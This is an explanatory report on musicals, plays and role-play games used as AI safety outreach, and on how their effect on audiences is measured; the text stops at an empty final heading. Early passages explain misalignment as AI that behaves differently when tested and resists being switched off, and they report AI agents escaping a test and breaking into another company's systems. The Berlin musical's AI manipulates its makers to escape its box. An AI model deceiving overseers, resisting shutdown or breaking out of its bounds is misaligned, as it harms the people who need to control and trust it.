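# Art, fiction and play as outreach for AI safety, and the evidence on their effect

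## What is this outreach, and what is it supposed to achieve?

AI safety is research, policy work and campaigning to prevent serious harm from AI systems, mainly very capable ones. Its outreach to the public mostly takes familiar forms, such as articles, interviews and open letters. But some people in and around the field have also made musicals, plays, exhibitions, novels, short films and role-play games, thrown parties and held ceremonies. Most of them are worried about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

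### The worry

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Their engineers train such a system by rewarding some outputs and not others, rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and then test the result. This training can leave a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and tests can miss the problem if the system behaves differently when tested. Misalignment is a bug in a weak system, but it could be fatal in one that can out-plan its makers, even if the system has no hostility towards people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off.

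The speed of AI development adds to the worry. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control of the process. Each company also has rivals, so one that stops to check may fall behind. This is enough background to follow a musical on the subject, in which clever people build a machine, notice something odd about it, release it anyway because a competitor is close behind, and find that they cannot take it back.

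Experts disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance at 10 to 20%. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* lists the incident among the reasons for public unease. The break-in is good evidence that AI systems can act outside the bounds their makers set, but much weaker evidence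 about extinction.

### From elite institutions to the public

For years hardly anyone in the field tried to explain existential risk to the public. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and this spending led to a stream of people taking jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Many of them came from two overlapping movements, effective altruism (EA), whose members try to use quantitative reasoning to do the most good they can, and the rationalist community, which grew up around blogs about clear thinking.

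Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from the spring of 2026, gives two reasons why they kept to that circle. Ordinary people were not drafting policy, so time spent on them seemed wasted, and publicity might start the race that the field hoped to prevent. That fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the worry from blogs to a wider readership, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

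AI safety's turn to the public began around 2023 and became a funded strategy in 2025 and 2026. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist community's best-known writer, argued in *TIME* magazine that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. About a year later, a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts found that insularity was one of their two main complaints about their own field. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, opened a fund for digital media, which had paid for 30 projects by April 2026. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares went on tour with it. By early 2026 the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, was training established video makers to cover AI.

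Not everyone in the field welcomes it. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy whom Transformer interviewed, expects a popular movement to drop existential risk in favour of whatever draws crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, and to lose the field its credibility as a source of expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that organise voters will shape the result. Their dispute is about politics, but it applies to a play as much as to a protest, because an artist can leave an audience angrier at AI companies without conveying anything about misalignment. Whether that counts as success depends on what the artist intended.

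### Five goals

People who make this kind of work tend to speak of "raising awareness", which runs together at least five different aims.

The simplest aim is to raise concern, as when ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored an episode of a popular YouTube science show. A second is to convey an idea. The video maker Drew Spartz, for example, now tells stories about particular ways a superhuman AI could take over. A third is to influence the people who build AI, as Bostrom did with his book. A fourth is recruitment, meaning moving someone into paid, volunteer or student work on AI safety. John Sherman, who had worked in television and video production for decades, says he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. Finally, some of this work holds a community together, like the Secular Solstice,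 an evening of songs and speeches that rationalists put on for one another each winter.

| Goal | Audience it needs | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Raising concern | Many outsiders, meaning people with no earlier tie to AI safety, EA or the rationalist community | More worry than among similar people who did not see the work |
| Conveying an idea | Outsiders willing to follow an argument | Correct answers to questions about the idea, some weeks later |
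| Influencing people who build AI | A small number of researchers, executives and investors | Different decisions, in the direction the maker wanted |
| Recruiting | People with useful skills and the freedom to change course | Moves into the field that would not otherwise have happened |
| Holding a community together | People already in the field | Members who stay, and who cope better with the work |

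An event can achieve one of these goals and fail at another. If nine in ten seats at a show go to people who already work on AI safety, the organisers may have served their community well but raised hardly any concern. Recruitment, unlike raising concern, can succeed by changing only a few people. Three new researchers from a thousand spectators would be an excellent result, but no survey of the average spectator would detect it. Outreach can also move the people who build AI in an unintended direction. After Bostrom wrote about the dangers of superintelligence, some of the people he reached set up a company to build it.

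Choosing a story over a lecture makes most sense for the first two goals. Psychologists think that absorption in a story, which they call narrative transportation, lowers the urge to argue back.

### How worried people already are

Outreach meant to make the American public worry about AI would, in late 2026, reach a public that is already worried. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that drew their respondents at random, leaving out the many polls that anyone can sign up to answer. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. In the newest, which Ipsos ran with 2,545 respondents on 9–13 October 2026 for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In late September, the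 AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64% said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Polls differ on how many Americans worry about extinction, probably mostly because of their wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Ipsos survey two weeks later found that only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were "somewhat concerned", and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. The other 38% were very concerned, which is close to the Ipsos figure. So about a third of Americans are strongly worried, and about as many again say they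 are concerned when a pollster raises the subject.

They worry more about other dangers. In the Ipsos survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, while extinction ranked last among the dangers listed. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year before. Fear of extinction does not always go with dislike of AI. In a German survey of 1,006 people by the industry association Bitkom, which etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) summarises, 49% feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity, but 56% still thought AI was more of an opportunity than a risk.

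If a play's organisers ask the audience "are you worried about AI?", many of those who say yes will have been worried before they bought a ticket. The play has more room to change what people think of the specific argument about misalignment, and how much they think extinction matters compared with jobs and hacking.

### News moves opinion too

Can campaigners take credit for the worry that exists? The longest series gives them little help. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves them more concerned than excited. The share saying so was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and then 51%, 50% and 52% in the three years after that. Nearly all the rise fell in the year when ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched late in 2022, was new to most people, and before the fellowships and media funds existed. While the money for outreach grew,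 the average stood still. (It hides some movement, since concern has gone on climbing among adults under 30.)

Pew finished its latest interviews on 28 June 2026, before the OpenAI break-in and the autumn's warnings, which have probably changed some people's views. In September a researcher at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction. A colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Leading AI companies also called for a slowdown, and 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed that news.

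But the measured shifts are small or ambiguous. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 39% of Americans saw a negative effect of AI on society in September, up from 36% in August, but the margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September. The largest shift is partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Party loyalty may explain part of that difference, since President Trump has called the warnings a hoax. The incidents and warnings of 2026 probably pushed opinion towards concern, but they coincided with the outreach and an election campaign,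 and no national poll can separate the effects of the three.

Older fiction also comes up when people talk about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear is for his job. When he talked about where AI might lead, he brought up *Terminator*, a film no AI safety group funded, and added that people relate to it.

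### A ladder of evidence

Evidence on any of these works can be ranked, roughly from weakest to strongest: reach, audience reaction, change between before and after, randomised comparison, lasting change, and behaviour. A hypothetical theatre shows how these differ.

Suppose a company stages a play about a machine that escapes its makers' control. Four hundred people in the town ask for seats, but the theatre has only two hundred, so the manager draws lots. Reach is the number of people who came, two hundred. (For an online video, it would be views or viewer-minutes, the total minutes watched by all viewers.) Reaction is what the audience thought of the play, and nine in ten write on a card that it was powerful. That is useful to anyone who wants to put on good plays, but people can love a play without changing any of their opinions.

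Next, the organisers ask the same people the same question before and after the play. At booking, those who later got seats rated their worry about AI at 6.5 out of 10 on average. In the foyer after the show, their average is 7.5. Did the play cause the one-point rise?

The town as a whole would have said 5. People who apply to see a play about dangerous machines already differ from people who stay at home, which is called self-selection. Anyone who compared the audience with the town would have credited the play with 1.5 points of difference that existed before it began. The before-and-after survey avoids that mistake, though self-selection can return if only the enthusiasts stay to fill in the second form. Surveying people in the foyer also creates a demand effect, because the playwright is standing by the door, everyone can see which answers she hopes for, and some people give them.

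The organisers also need the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the play. Between booking and performance, the news was full of an AI break-in. The two hundred people who lost the draw have not seen the play, but when the organisers ask them the same question that evening, their average has also risen, from 6.5 to 6.9. So 0.4 of the audience's one-point rise would have happened anyway, which leaves 0.6 to attribute to the play. Because chance alone decided who got a seat, this is a randomised experiment, and comparing winners with losers is fairer than any comparison with the town could be.

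A week later, a polling firm with no visible tie to the theatre asks both groups the question again, among twenty others. The playgoers are at 7.2 and the rest still at 6.9. The gap has halved from 0.6 to 0.3, partly because the playgoers' enthusiasm has faded and partly because some of them were just being polite the first time. After six months the gap is 0.1. An organiser who surveyed people only in the foyer would have reported an effect ten times as large as the one that lasted.

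Even the lottery measures the play's effect only on people who wanted to see it. People who would never have applied might have been indifferent or annoyed. A shift on a ten-point scale also doesn't mean that anyone will act on it.

Behaviour sits at the top of the ladder for that reason, but only when it comes with a comparison. If eight of the playgoers joined a course on AI safety within the year, and six of the people who lost the draw did too, the difference would be only two people, which luck could easily produce. Most stories of recruitment give only the first number. Sherman credits an article with bringing him into the field, and he may well be right, but so much else was available about AI in 2023 that something he read a month later might have had the same effect.

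The strongest kinds of evidence will never be available for some goals. Nobody can randomly assign the founders of AI companies to read a novel or not, so evidence of influence on them has to come from what they wrote and said at the time and what they did next.

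## What have AI safety groups put on stage and in galleries?

Three comic musicals about AI that outgrows its makers played in 2024 and 2025, one each in Berlin, Edinburgh and San Francisco. People who work in AI led all three. Each team sought money on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, and published its show's purpose, expected cost and risks there. Few theatre companies publish such details. The teams were much less thorough about finding out how the shows affected their audiences.

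### Berlin: *Out of This Box*

*Out of This Box: The Last Musical (Written by Humans)* is set at Celephaïs, a small San Francisco startup that accidentally creates a superintelligence called Jean-Luc. Jean-Luc wants to be accepted as a conscious being and to escape its high-security box, so it sets its makers against one another. Their own preoccupations make this easy. Markus, the engineer, dreams of fame as the creator of the first artificial consciousness. Sam, the chief executive, is a libertarian on the run from the government who wants the AI to make cheese commercials. Bruno from HR doesn't believe a machine can be truly intelligent and just wants to relax. Only Cassy, the new ethics intern, sees the danger. *The Last Musical (Written by Humans)*, an early web page about the project, describes her as a vegan utilitarian and a member of "Impactful Generosity", a joke about effective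 altruism that few people outside the movement would catch.

Stephan Wäldchen, an AI researcher who also does stand-up comedy, wrote the show with Lara Weber, a composer and pianist. They began it to alert the public to runaway AI progress. Once the news was full of that, they decided the show should make the case for regulation. Manifund's *Out of This Box* records that they had restated their aims again by the spring of 2025, when they were raising money for a full production. They wanted to explain specific ideas to a general audience, including misalignment, superhuman persuasion and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They also wanted to encourage engineers and possible whistleblowers inside AI companies to do the right thing, even if they suffered for it. The team's most ambitious budget included a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, possibly because most of those insiders don't live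 in Berlin.

After a month of rehearsals, the team tried out a shortened version at EAGxBerlin 2024, a regional effective altruism (EA) conference. About 300 people from the conference watched it, along with 70 who had no connection with EA. According to the team, an informal poll indicated that the show had encouraged many people to think about and discuss AI safety. They don't say what they asked, how many people answered or how many gave that response. It's also unclear whether they mean many of the 70 outsiders or many of the whole audience, four-fifths of whom had come for a conference where AI safety is a staple subject. This is audience reaction, near the bottom of the ladder, and some of it is probably politeness, since the show's own team collected it.

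Even a better poll could have missed misunderstandings if it measured only concern. Jean-Luc is a rebel who wants recognition and freedom. Those are human wishes, and a misaligned system could be dangerous without them. A spectator could follow the plot and leave more worried, yet still misunderstand why AI could be dangerous. The team could have checked by asking spectators, a month later, why a machine with no grudge against anyone might resist being switched off.

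### Kidd's $6,400

The full version runs for two hours and twenty minutes, and the team drew up three budgets for it. With €17,250 they would hire five actors without understudies, borrow cameras and make most of the costumes from what they had. With €29,800 they could add understudies and a brass section. With €62,400 they could pay for a professional set designer, a studio album and the Bay Area trip. By 9 June 2025 they had raised $16,905 (about €15,000 at the time), which was less than the smallest budget, but they went ahead.

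More than a third of that money came from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Manifund gives some people in the field a budget to grant at their own discretion. Kidd gave the musical $6,400 from his budget and published his reasons, which are more careful than anything the three teams wrote about the value of their own shows.

He had found the show hilarious and recognised real personalities and factions of the AI race in its characters. He thought that extinction has little mass appeal as a subject, but that dark comedies can be very popular. He also didn't expect the field's large funders, such as Open Philanthropy, to start paying for plays any time soon, so his money was likely to make a difference.

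Kidd also doubted that the show would become popular internationally, even if it did well in Berlin, and he thought it might achieve little if only a niche EA audience liked it. He advised the producers to screen it for people outside EA, survey them and perhaps change the show to widen its appeal. He noted that the same money would have paid an AI safety researcher for about three weeks. He chose the musical because Open Philanthropy had recently invited research proposals, so researchers had plenty of other places to seek funding.

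At $6,400 for three weeks, a researcher costs about $110,000 a year, so everything the team had raised by June would have paid for about eight weeks of research. The show wouldn't have to achieve very much to be worth more than that. Bringing in one capable person who would otherwise have stayed out of the field would probably be enough, though the gain is smaller than it seems, since the recruit also needs a salary and may take a post that someone nearly as good would have filled. If the show gave several hundred people in EA a good evening, it may have helped to hold a community together, but the team wasn't raising money for that. Kidd's argument also depends on how easily researchers could find funding in early 2025. In a year when good research proposals were going unfunded, losing three weeks of a researcher's time would be a greater loss.

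The team behind *The Last Musical (Written by Humans)* booked two Berlin theatres for September 2025. According to visitBerlin's listing for the general public, the show's subjects include love, startup culture, polyamory and the end of the world, and fans arranged a free party before one performance. The cast also performed at that year's EAGxBerlin. Manifund's page has an audience count for the 2024 preview but not for the 2025 shows, and it has no survey results from outsiders.

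It is easier to trace where the recordings were shown. LISA, a London centre for AI safety researchers, drew 60 people to a screening. Its invitation mentions earlier screenings at MATS, at EA conferences in Oslo and Prague, and at several ML4Good bootcamps, which are short courses in AI safety. Another took place at Lighthaven, a rationalist-run venue in Berkeley. All of these audiences were insiders. One viewer, Leon Lang, commented on Manifund that most people in the community would probably enjoy the musical, but that he was less certain about outsiders. Kidd's worry about a niche audience therefore seems right for the recordings. The theatre performances may have reached more outsiders, since anyone in Berlin could buy a ticket.

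### Edinburgh: *AI: Save Our Souls*

Igor Labutin's *AI: Save Our Souls* had six performances at the 2025 Edinburgh Festival Fringe, where many small shows compete for an audience. In the show, Steve, a programmer, is hopelessly in love with Celeste. His friend Aster proposes that they create an AI, which starts as a funny toy and becomes a weapon in the wrong hands. The official Fringe listing also mentions a "love triangle with AI". Labutin is a machine-learning researcher, and this was his first work for the theatre. He wrote the script and all the music, found a team and got the show on stage in six months, funding it almost entirely with about £25,000 of his own savings. His director, Victoria Klipova, had already worked on more than 30 productions.

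The show's best idea is its final scene, which changed every time. Before each performance, people in the audience answered a few questions online about who they were, how they felt about AI and what future they would choose, and the show used their answers in the scene. Labutin describes this on Manifund as "personalized propaganda". His theory is that people who watch a machine use their own data to persuade them will understand AI persuasion in a way they couldn't from a lecture.

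Labutin also learned from it how each audience felt about AI at the start, which gave him the first half of a before-and-after survey. He could have asked again at the end with almost no extra effort.

Labutin's appeal for more money rests on ticket sales, friendly feedback and a review. He sold over half the tickets after spending only £430 on marketing. The review, Joe Lang's *AI: Save Our Souls* (2025) for the website North West End UK, gave the show four stars out of five, but as a whole it is less flattering than the parts Labutin quotes. Lang enjoyed himself and liked the songs, but he called the commentary on AI "quite surface level" and thought it might add nothing new to the conversation. The singers had no microphones, and he struggled to make out many of the lyrics even from the second row, which is a serious fault in a show meant to convey ideas through songs. He laughed a lot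 at the final scene but found it unsatisfying as an end to the story. He was careful not to give the ending away, so he may have left something out, but his review doesn't suggest that the scene made him feel the power of personalised propaganda.

Labutin responded to the technical complaints by planning better sound for a full-length version in 2026. He also planned discussions with AI researchers after each performance, surveys, and follow-up interviews. He sought £89,330 for three performances, or nearly £30,000 each, in cities with many AI companies and policymakers. His Manifund page mentions no performance since Edinburgh.

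### San Francisco: *Silicon Valley: The Musical*

Most of the jokes in *Silicon Valley: The Musical* are about money. Quinn and Dave drop out of university, move into a group house, learn to reject investors until the investors beg to invest, and build household robots that accidentally become conscious. In the second act, a bitter investor takes revenge, and the audience votes on the future of AI at a hearing in Congress. The writers were Kyle Morris, a former AI engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise; Scott Fitsimones, who runs a startup; and Belinda Mo, a graduate student in AI at Stanford.

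On Manifund, the writers called the show "A Trojan Horse for AI Safety". They expected people to come for the jokes about tech culture, stay for the songs and leave thinking about AI consciousness. Friends would then hear them humming and ask what the tune was. The writers also expected some people to object that the show trivialises AI safety, and answered that comedy is one of the best ways to get people to think critically about important topics. They offered no evidence for this claim.

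The plot is a bigger problem than the jokes, because it is about whether robots have feelings. Theatre Bay Area's casting notice, *Silicon Valley*, describes a professor who opens Quinn's mind to the possibility that her robots are conscious and need protection from forces that wish to destroy them. That is a different subject from the danger of machines that people can't control. Sympathy for the robots could even make spectators slower to support an off switch, if they come to think it cruel to switch off a robot. The writers also wanted to ask what happens when people build things smarter than themselves, but a spectator could follow everything about robot consciousness without becoming more worried about existential risk.

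The writers performed to 150 people at a sold-out show in 2024. For October 2025 they planned five performances for about 1,000 people, many of them from big AI companies or AI startups. The run they then advertised at the Potrero Stage theatre seems to have been slightly shorter. The casting notice offers actors $100 per show and estimates a total of $400, which implies four performances, and Product Hunt's *Silicon Valley The Musical* lists the show for four days, from 16 to 19 October. Four performances would have needed an average of 250 people each to reach the target. None of the listings includes an attendance count, so they don't show whether it was met. Scott Hendersen, a donor who had seen a preview, reported that the whole room laughed almost to tears. His only worry was that the show might stay niche, a worry Kidd also had about Berlin.

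### What a seat cost

| Show | Money | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin preview, 2024 (result) | €3,013 in donations towards costs | About 370 | €8 |
| Edinburgh run, 2025 (result) | About £25,000 | Over half the seats at six shows, number of seats not stated | £83 if the room had 100 seats and half were full |
| San Francisco run, 2025 (plan) | $10,000 sought | About 1,000 | $10 |

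The Berlin and San Francisco figures are far too low. Audiences at the Berlin staging and at later screenings gave the €3,013, and the team covered the rest with their own time and money. The San Francisco figure is based on an assumed audience that may not have come, and its budget includes nothing for actors. The writers also listed a larger budget of $20,000, but its items add up to $30,500. Labutin's £25,000 covers writing, composing, travel, casting and staging, and his show probably looks expensive mainly because he counted more of what he spent.

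All three figures leave out most of the labour. The smallest Berlin budget had €500 per actor for 31 rehearsals and the performances, or at most €16 a session. Musicians got a similar offer of €500 and a share of any further income, according to Jobbird's *Out Of This Box! The Last Musical (Written By Humans)*. If a rehearsal lasts three hours, five actors put in 465 hours before opening night. At $14.50 an hour, the team's own figure for the minimum wage, those hours would cost about $6,700, more than twice the budget for the whole cast, and that excludes the time spent writing songs. In San Francisco, the casting notice asked volunteers for about ten hours a week over two months, so their $400 came to about $5 an hour. Funcheap's *Silicon Valley* advertised one night there with tickets at $35 and all proceeds going to actors and staff. The show also had a small arts grant.

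Enthusiasts will work like this for a project they love, but a funder who wanted ten such shows would have to pay closer to normal wages. Some of the volunteers are also AI researchers, who could spend some of that time on research instead. At the salary Kidd's comparison implies, two months of Wäldchen's working time would be worth more than all the donations the musical had raised by June 2025, though not all the evenings and weekends spent on the show would otherwise have gone into research.

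### Makers with other worries

On 23 May 2025 King's College London put on a 35-minute workshop concert of *Humans in the Loop*, a musical about harm that AI is already doing. The lyricist and director Lucy Bell, the composer James Otto and the researcher Johanna Walker made it with funding from the college. Fin Capslock, a stand-in for OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, compares bringing an AI model into the world with bringing up a child. Lakshmi earns a low wage in Mumbai labelling data to train an AI while raising a child. A mother and daughter deal with AI's effect on young people's self-image. The show includes a call for data labellers to form a union.

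Bell thinks the focus on extinction is misplaced. In King's College London's *Humans in the Loop* (2025), she complains that people ask whether extinction is on the horizon but not how AI is screening out CVs that contain the word "netball". (Netball is played mostly by women, so such a filter would discriminate against them.) She doesn't argue that extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten, the low end of Hinton's range, could agree with her about the CVs and still consider extinction the greater danger. But Bell may find it easier to persuade an audience, because most adults have applied for a job and Americans already worry more about jobs than about extinction.

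Walker hoped the show would inspire people to do something about the problems it portrayed. The college's account of the evening mentions a panel discussion afterwards but no survey.

The IEAI, a Munich research institute for AI ethics, tried harder to find out what people thought of its 2025 play *The Third Voice*. The makers drew on interviews with experts and turned the foyer into a small exhibition, where more than 250 people could walk among transparent boxes covered in printed quotations and listen to short recordings of the experts. IEAI's *Debriefing Session at TUM Think Tank* describes a later meeting where participants chose from a list of questions and wrote their thoughts on sticky notes. One question was whether the event had been accessible and meaningful to people with varying levels of prior knowledge, which is close to what Kidd wanted the Berlin team to find out. But people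 who attend a debriefing are likely to be the keen ones, and they can only guess how the play struck people who knew less than they did.

### What one company asked its audience

The most detailed audience survey comes from Improbotics, an improv troupe that performs with language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The troupe wasn't trying to warn anyone about extinction. At the 2023 Edinburgh Fringe it gave 26 shows to more than 1,750 people. In some scenes a small robot spoke the models' lines. In others a human actor heard the lines through an earpiece and had to make them fit the scene, while a colleague with a tablet chose which ones to send. *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) reports what 150 of the spectators, about one in twelve, said about the shows.

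Most respondents had been curious about robots and AI before the show, and curiosity was the main reason they came. The questionnaire covered whether the AI did better than they expected, whether they were rooting for it and how human it seemed. Respondents rated the AI 76 out of 100 for being "ignorant of the scenes". After the show, 37% said they were more excited about using AI tools for creative work, and 16% said they were more optimistic about AI as a storyteller. No question dealt with danger. The closest was an option to say they had been afraid of robots or AI before the show, with no matching option for afterwards.

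People answered all of this in a single form, so "more excited" is their own account of how they had changed, with no earlier answers to check it against. They could choose only one answer, so anyone who left both keener on AI tools and less impressed by AI storytelling had to report one or the other. Branch and colleagues write at one point that a majority felt more excited about AI as a creative partner, which doesn't match the 37%. They say they offer the results for discussion and make no statistically significant claims.

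The method would still suit an AI safety show. Branch and colleagues had about five minutes to get each audience in or out, and they collected 150 responses with little more than a QR code. Labutin or Wäldchen could use a QR code to ask audiences two questions about AI risk before the show and again a month later, although a proper trial would need many more people.

A company that puts a real AI system on stage also has to consider how good the system is, because an audience that watches a clumsy machine may well go home reassured. One reviewer quoted by Branch and colleagues thoroughly enjoyed the evening and concluded that AI "isn't quite as advanced as we all feared", because it had struggled to play an investment banker who wants to be an astronaut. The show used ordinary models from 2023.

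## What do players take away from games about the AI race?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which players take the roles of governments, companies or other actors in a scenario. Unlike spectators at a musical, they can release a dangerous machine themselves. The best-documented exercise about AI is probably *Intelligence Rising*, in which a few people spend an afternoon playing the United States, China and two technology companies as AI grows more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of it. Three of the four authors designed the game and ran those sessions, so they know a great deal about how people play, but it is harder for a facilitator to see what players believe afterwards.

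### Where *Intelligence Rising* came from

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play ended badly and inspired him to make his own game. He began developing it in 2018 and worked on it with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

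The early games had almost no rules. Players could be presidents, generals or campaigners and do whatever they liked, so the outcome depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked. The team wrote the first full set of rules at a five-day workshop in 2019 and began testing an online version in 2020. By then, they had tried the game at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 people, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020). CSER now lists five versions: an online game, a tabletop game, an educational board game, and two free-form games, one for large groups and one for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen them since 2022.

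CSER is open about wanting to make "radically transformative AI" and its risks feel more plausible. The designers use this term for AI that changes life as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. They mainly want to reach policy teams in governments and companies, and students of AI governance, rather than the general public. They also want to teach players the main lessons of research on AI governance and to study how players think.

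### How a round works

A standard game lasts about four hours and has four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for hard power (armed force), soft power (influence) and cyber power (hacking). Teams also compete for AI "talent", which in the later rules means a mixture of researchers, data and computing power. Each round represents two years, and most games cover ten to fourteen years.

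The round begins with teams negotiating, either at the table or in private, and they can break their promises later. Each team then chooses two actions and describes them in ordinary language. For example, China might blockade Taiwan's chip exports, or the US might offer more visas to AI researchers. A government that uses both actions to try to win an election has none left for AI.

Each team also divides its talent among research projects, some of which make AI more powerful while others make it safer. The projects sit on a chart called the technology tree, where early discoveries unlock products and more advanced discoveries. A team can keep its actions or its research secret from everyone except the facilitator.

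The teams choose their actions before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. Under the 2020 rules, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it has put into a project. The facilitator decides the results of other actions using judgement, the teams' power scores and sometimes more dice. The facilitator then describes the world two years later, including any unaddressed harm from new AI products. Every second round, a die roll decides a US election, though unemployment or foreign interference can shift the odds.

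Most games end when a team builds radically transformative AI. The team can then wait or deploy it. If the team deploys, a final roll determines whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds. When several teams deploy, each rolls, and one failure means a bad ending for everyone.

In the debrief, the facilitator reveals the secrets, and players discuss what surprised them, how well they served their roles and which rulings they thought were wrong. Avin and colleagues consider this stage crucial, partly because it lets players challenge the facilitator's biases.

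### A game that ended in nuclear war

Five people from AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, played an online game with Gruetzemacher as facilitator. He and three of the players wrote accounts of it. Two of the players ran the US and spent six years of game time negotiating a treaty. The four teams agreed to share their safety research and to stop most work on making AI more powerful, but companies that no player controlled continued that work.

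China had meanwhile been secretly building its cyber power since the first round. Under the rules, a team would win outright if it stayed three points ahead of every other team in any one kind of power for a round, and China was getting close. To stop it, the US agreed to ignore Alphabet's breach of the treaty while Alphabet developed cyber weapons. Alphabet instead used the opportunity to openly pursue human-level AI.

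China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. Alphabet, with one unit of talent left, rolled for the final technology and failed. By then a populist had won the US presidency, and he responded with nuclear weapons. China's cyber advantage survived the strike, and China took control. It spent years checking the safety of its own AI, then rolled a ten-sided die and succeeded. The game ended with communist rule over the whole world.

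The players drew very different lessons from this. One of the Americans was unnerved by how readily he had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. By the time he saw what Alphabet was doing, he had used both his actions, and he spent two minutes in distress, unable to act. He wrote that he had never before had a gut feeling for how small mistakes might end the world.

The player who ran China concluded that ruthless actors who appear friendly can outmanoeuvre honest ones. But this player had chosen China beforehand to teach that lesson, expecting people from AI Safety Camp to be too trusting. Alphabet's player thought the biggest mistake of the game had been to do the research openly, rather than in secret or after winning support for it. That is a worrying lesson to take from an AI safety game, though the player had just lost, which may explain it.

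The player representing Alphabet had wanted to act secretly but hadn't understood how, so the events that led to nuclear war in the game were partly caused by confusion about the rules. Gruetzemacher thought a real company would have kept such work hidden, but he still called the game the most interesting he had run since the games moved online.

### What the designers learned from 43 games

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the companies almost always start racing when research is public. They spend a good deal of time telling governments how important safety is, but put most of their talent into more powerful AI. Espionage is common. Agreements to slow down are rare, and when the teams reach one, somebody usually cheats. In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks the leader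 to stop it from finishing.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offers the team with the finished system the option to delay because of safety concerns. No team has taken it, even though many players knew about AI safety and had argued for it in character. This is the most worrying result of the 43 games, and it deserves some weight because the players were free to choose otherwise. It is weaker evidence of what a real chief executive would do, because after four hours players want to see the ending, and a bad last roll does no real harm.

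Some research suggests that role-play can predict behaviour. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were bad at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. People who took the roles and interacted did much better. Researchers could check those predictions against what the real parties had decided, which nobody can yet do for the last stage of an AI race.

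Running the games made Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox much more worried about war between states over AI. It also made them more willing to accept China "winning" the race, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy, partly because players in the role of the Chinese government tended to put safety first. But those players' choices are poor evidence of how the Chinese government would act. Most players came from Europe or the US, many were already interested in AI safety, and the designers noticed that many felt less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones.

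### Did the players change their minds?

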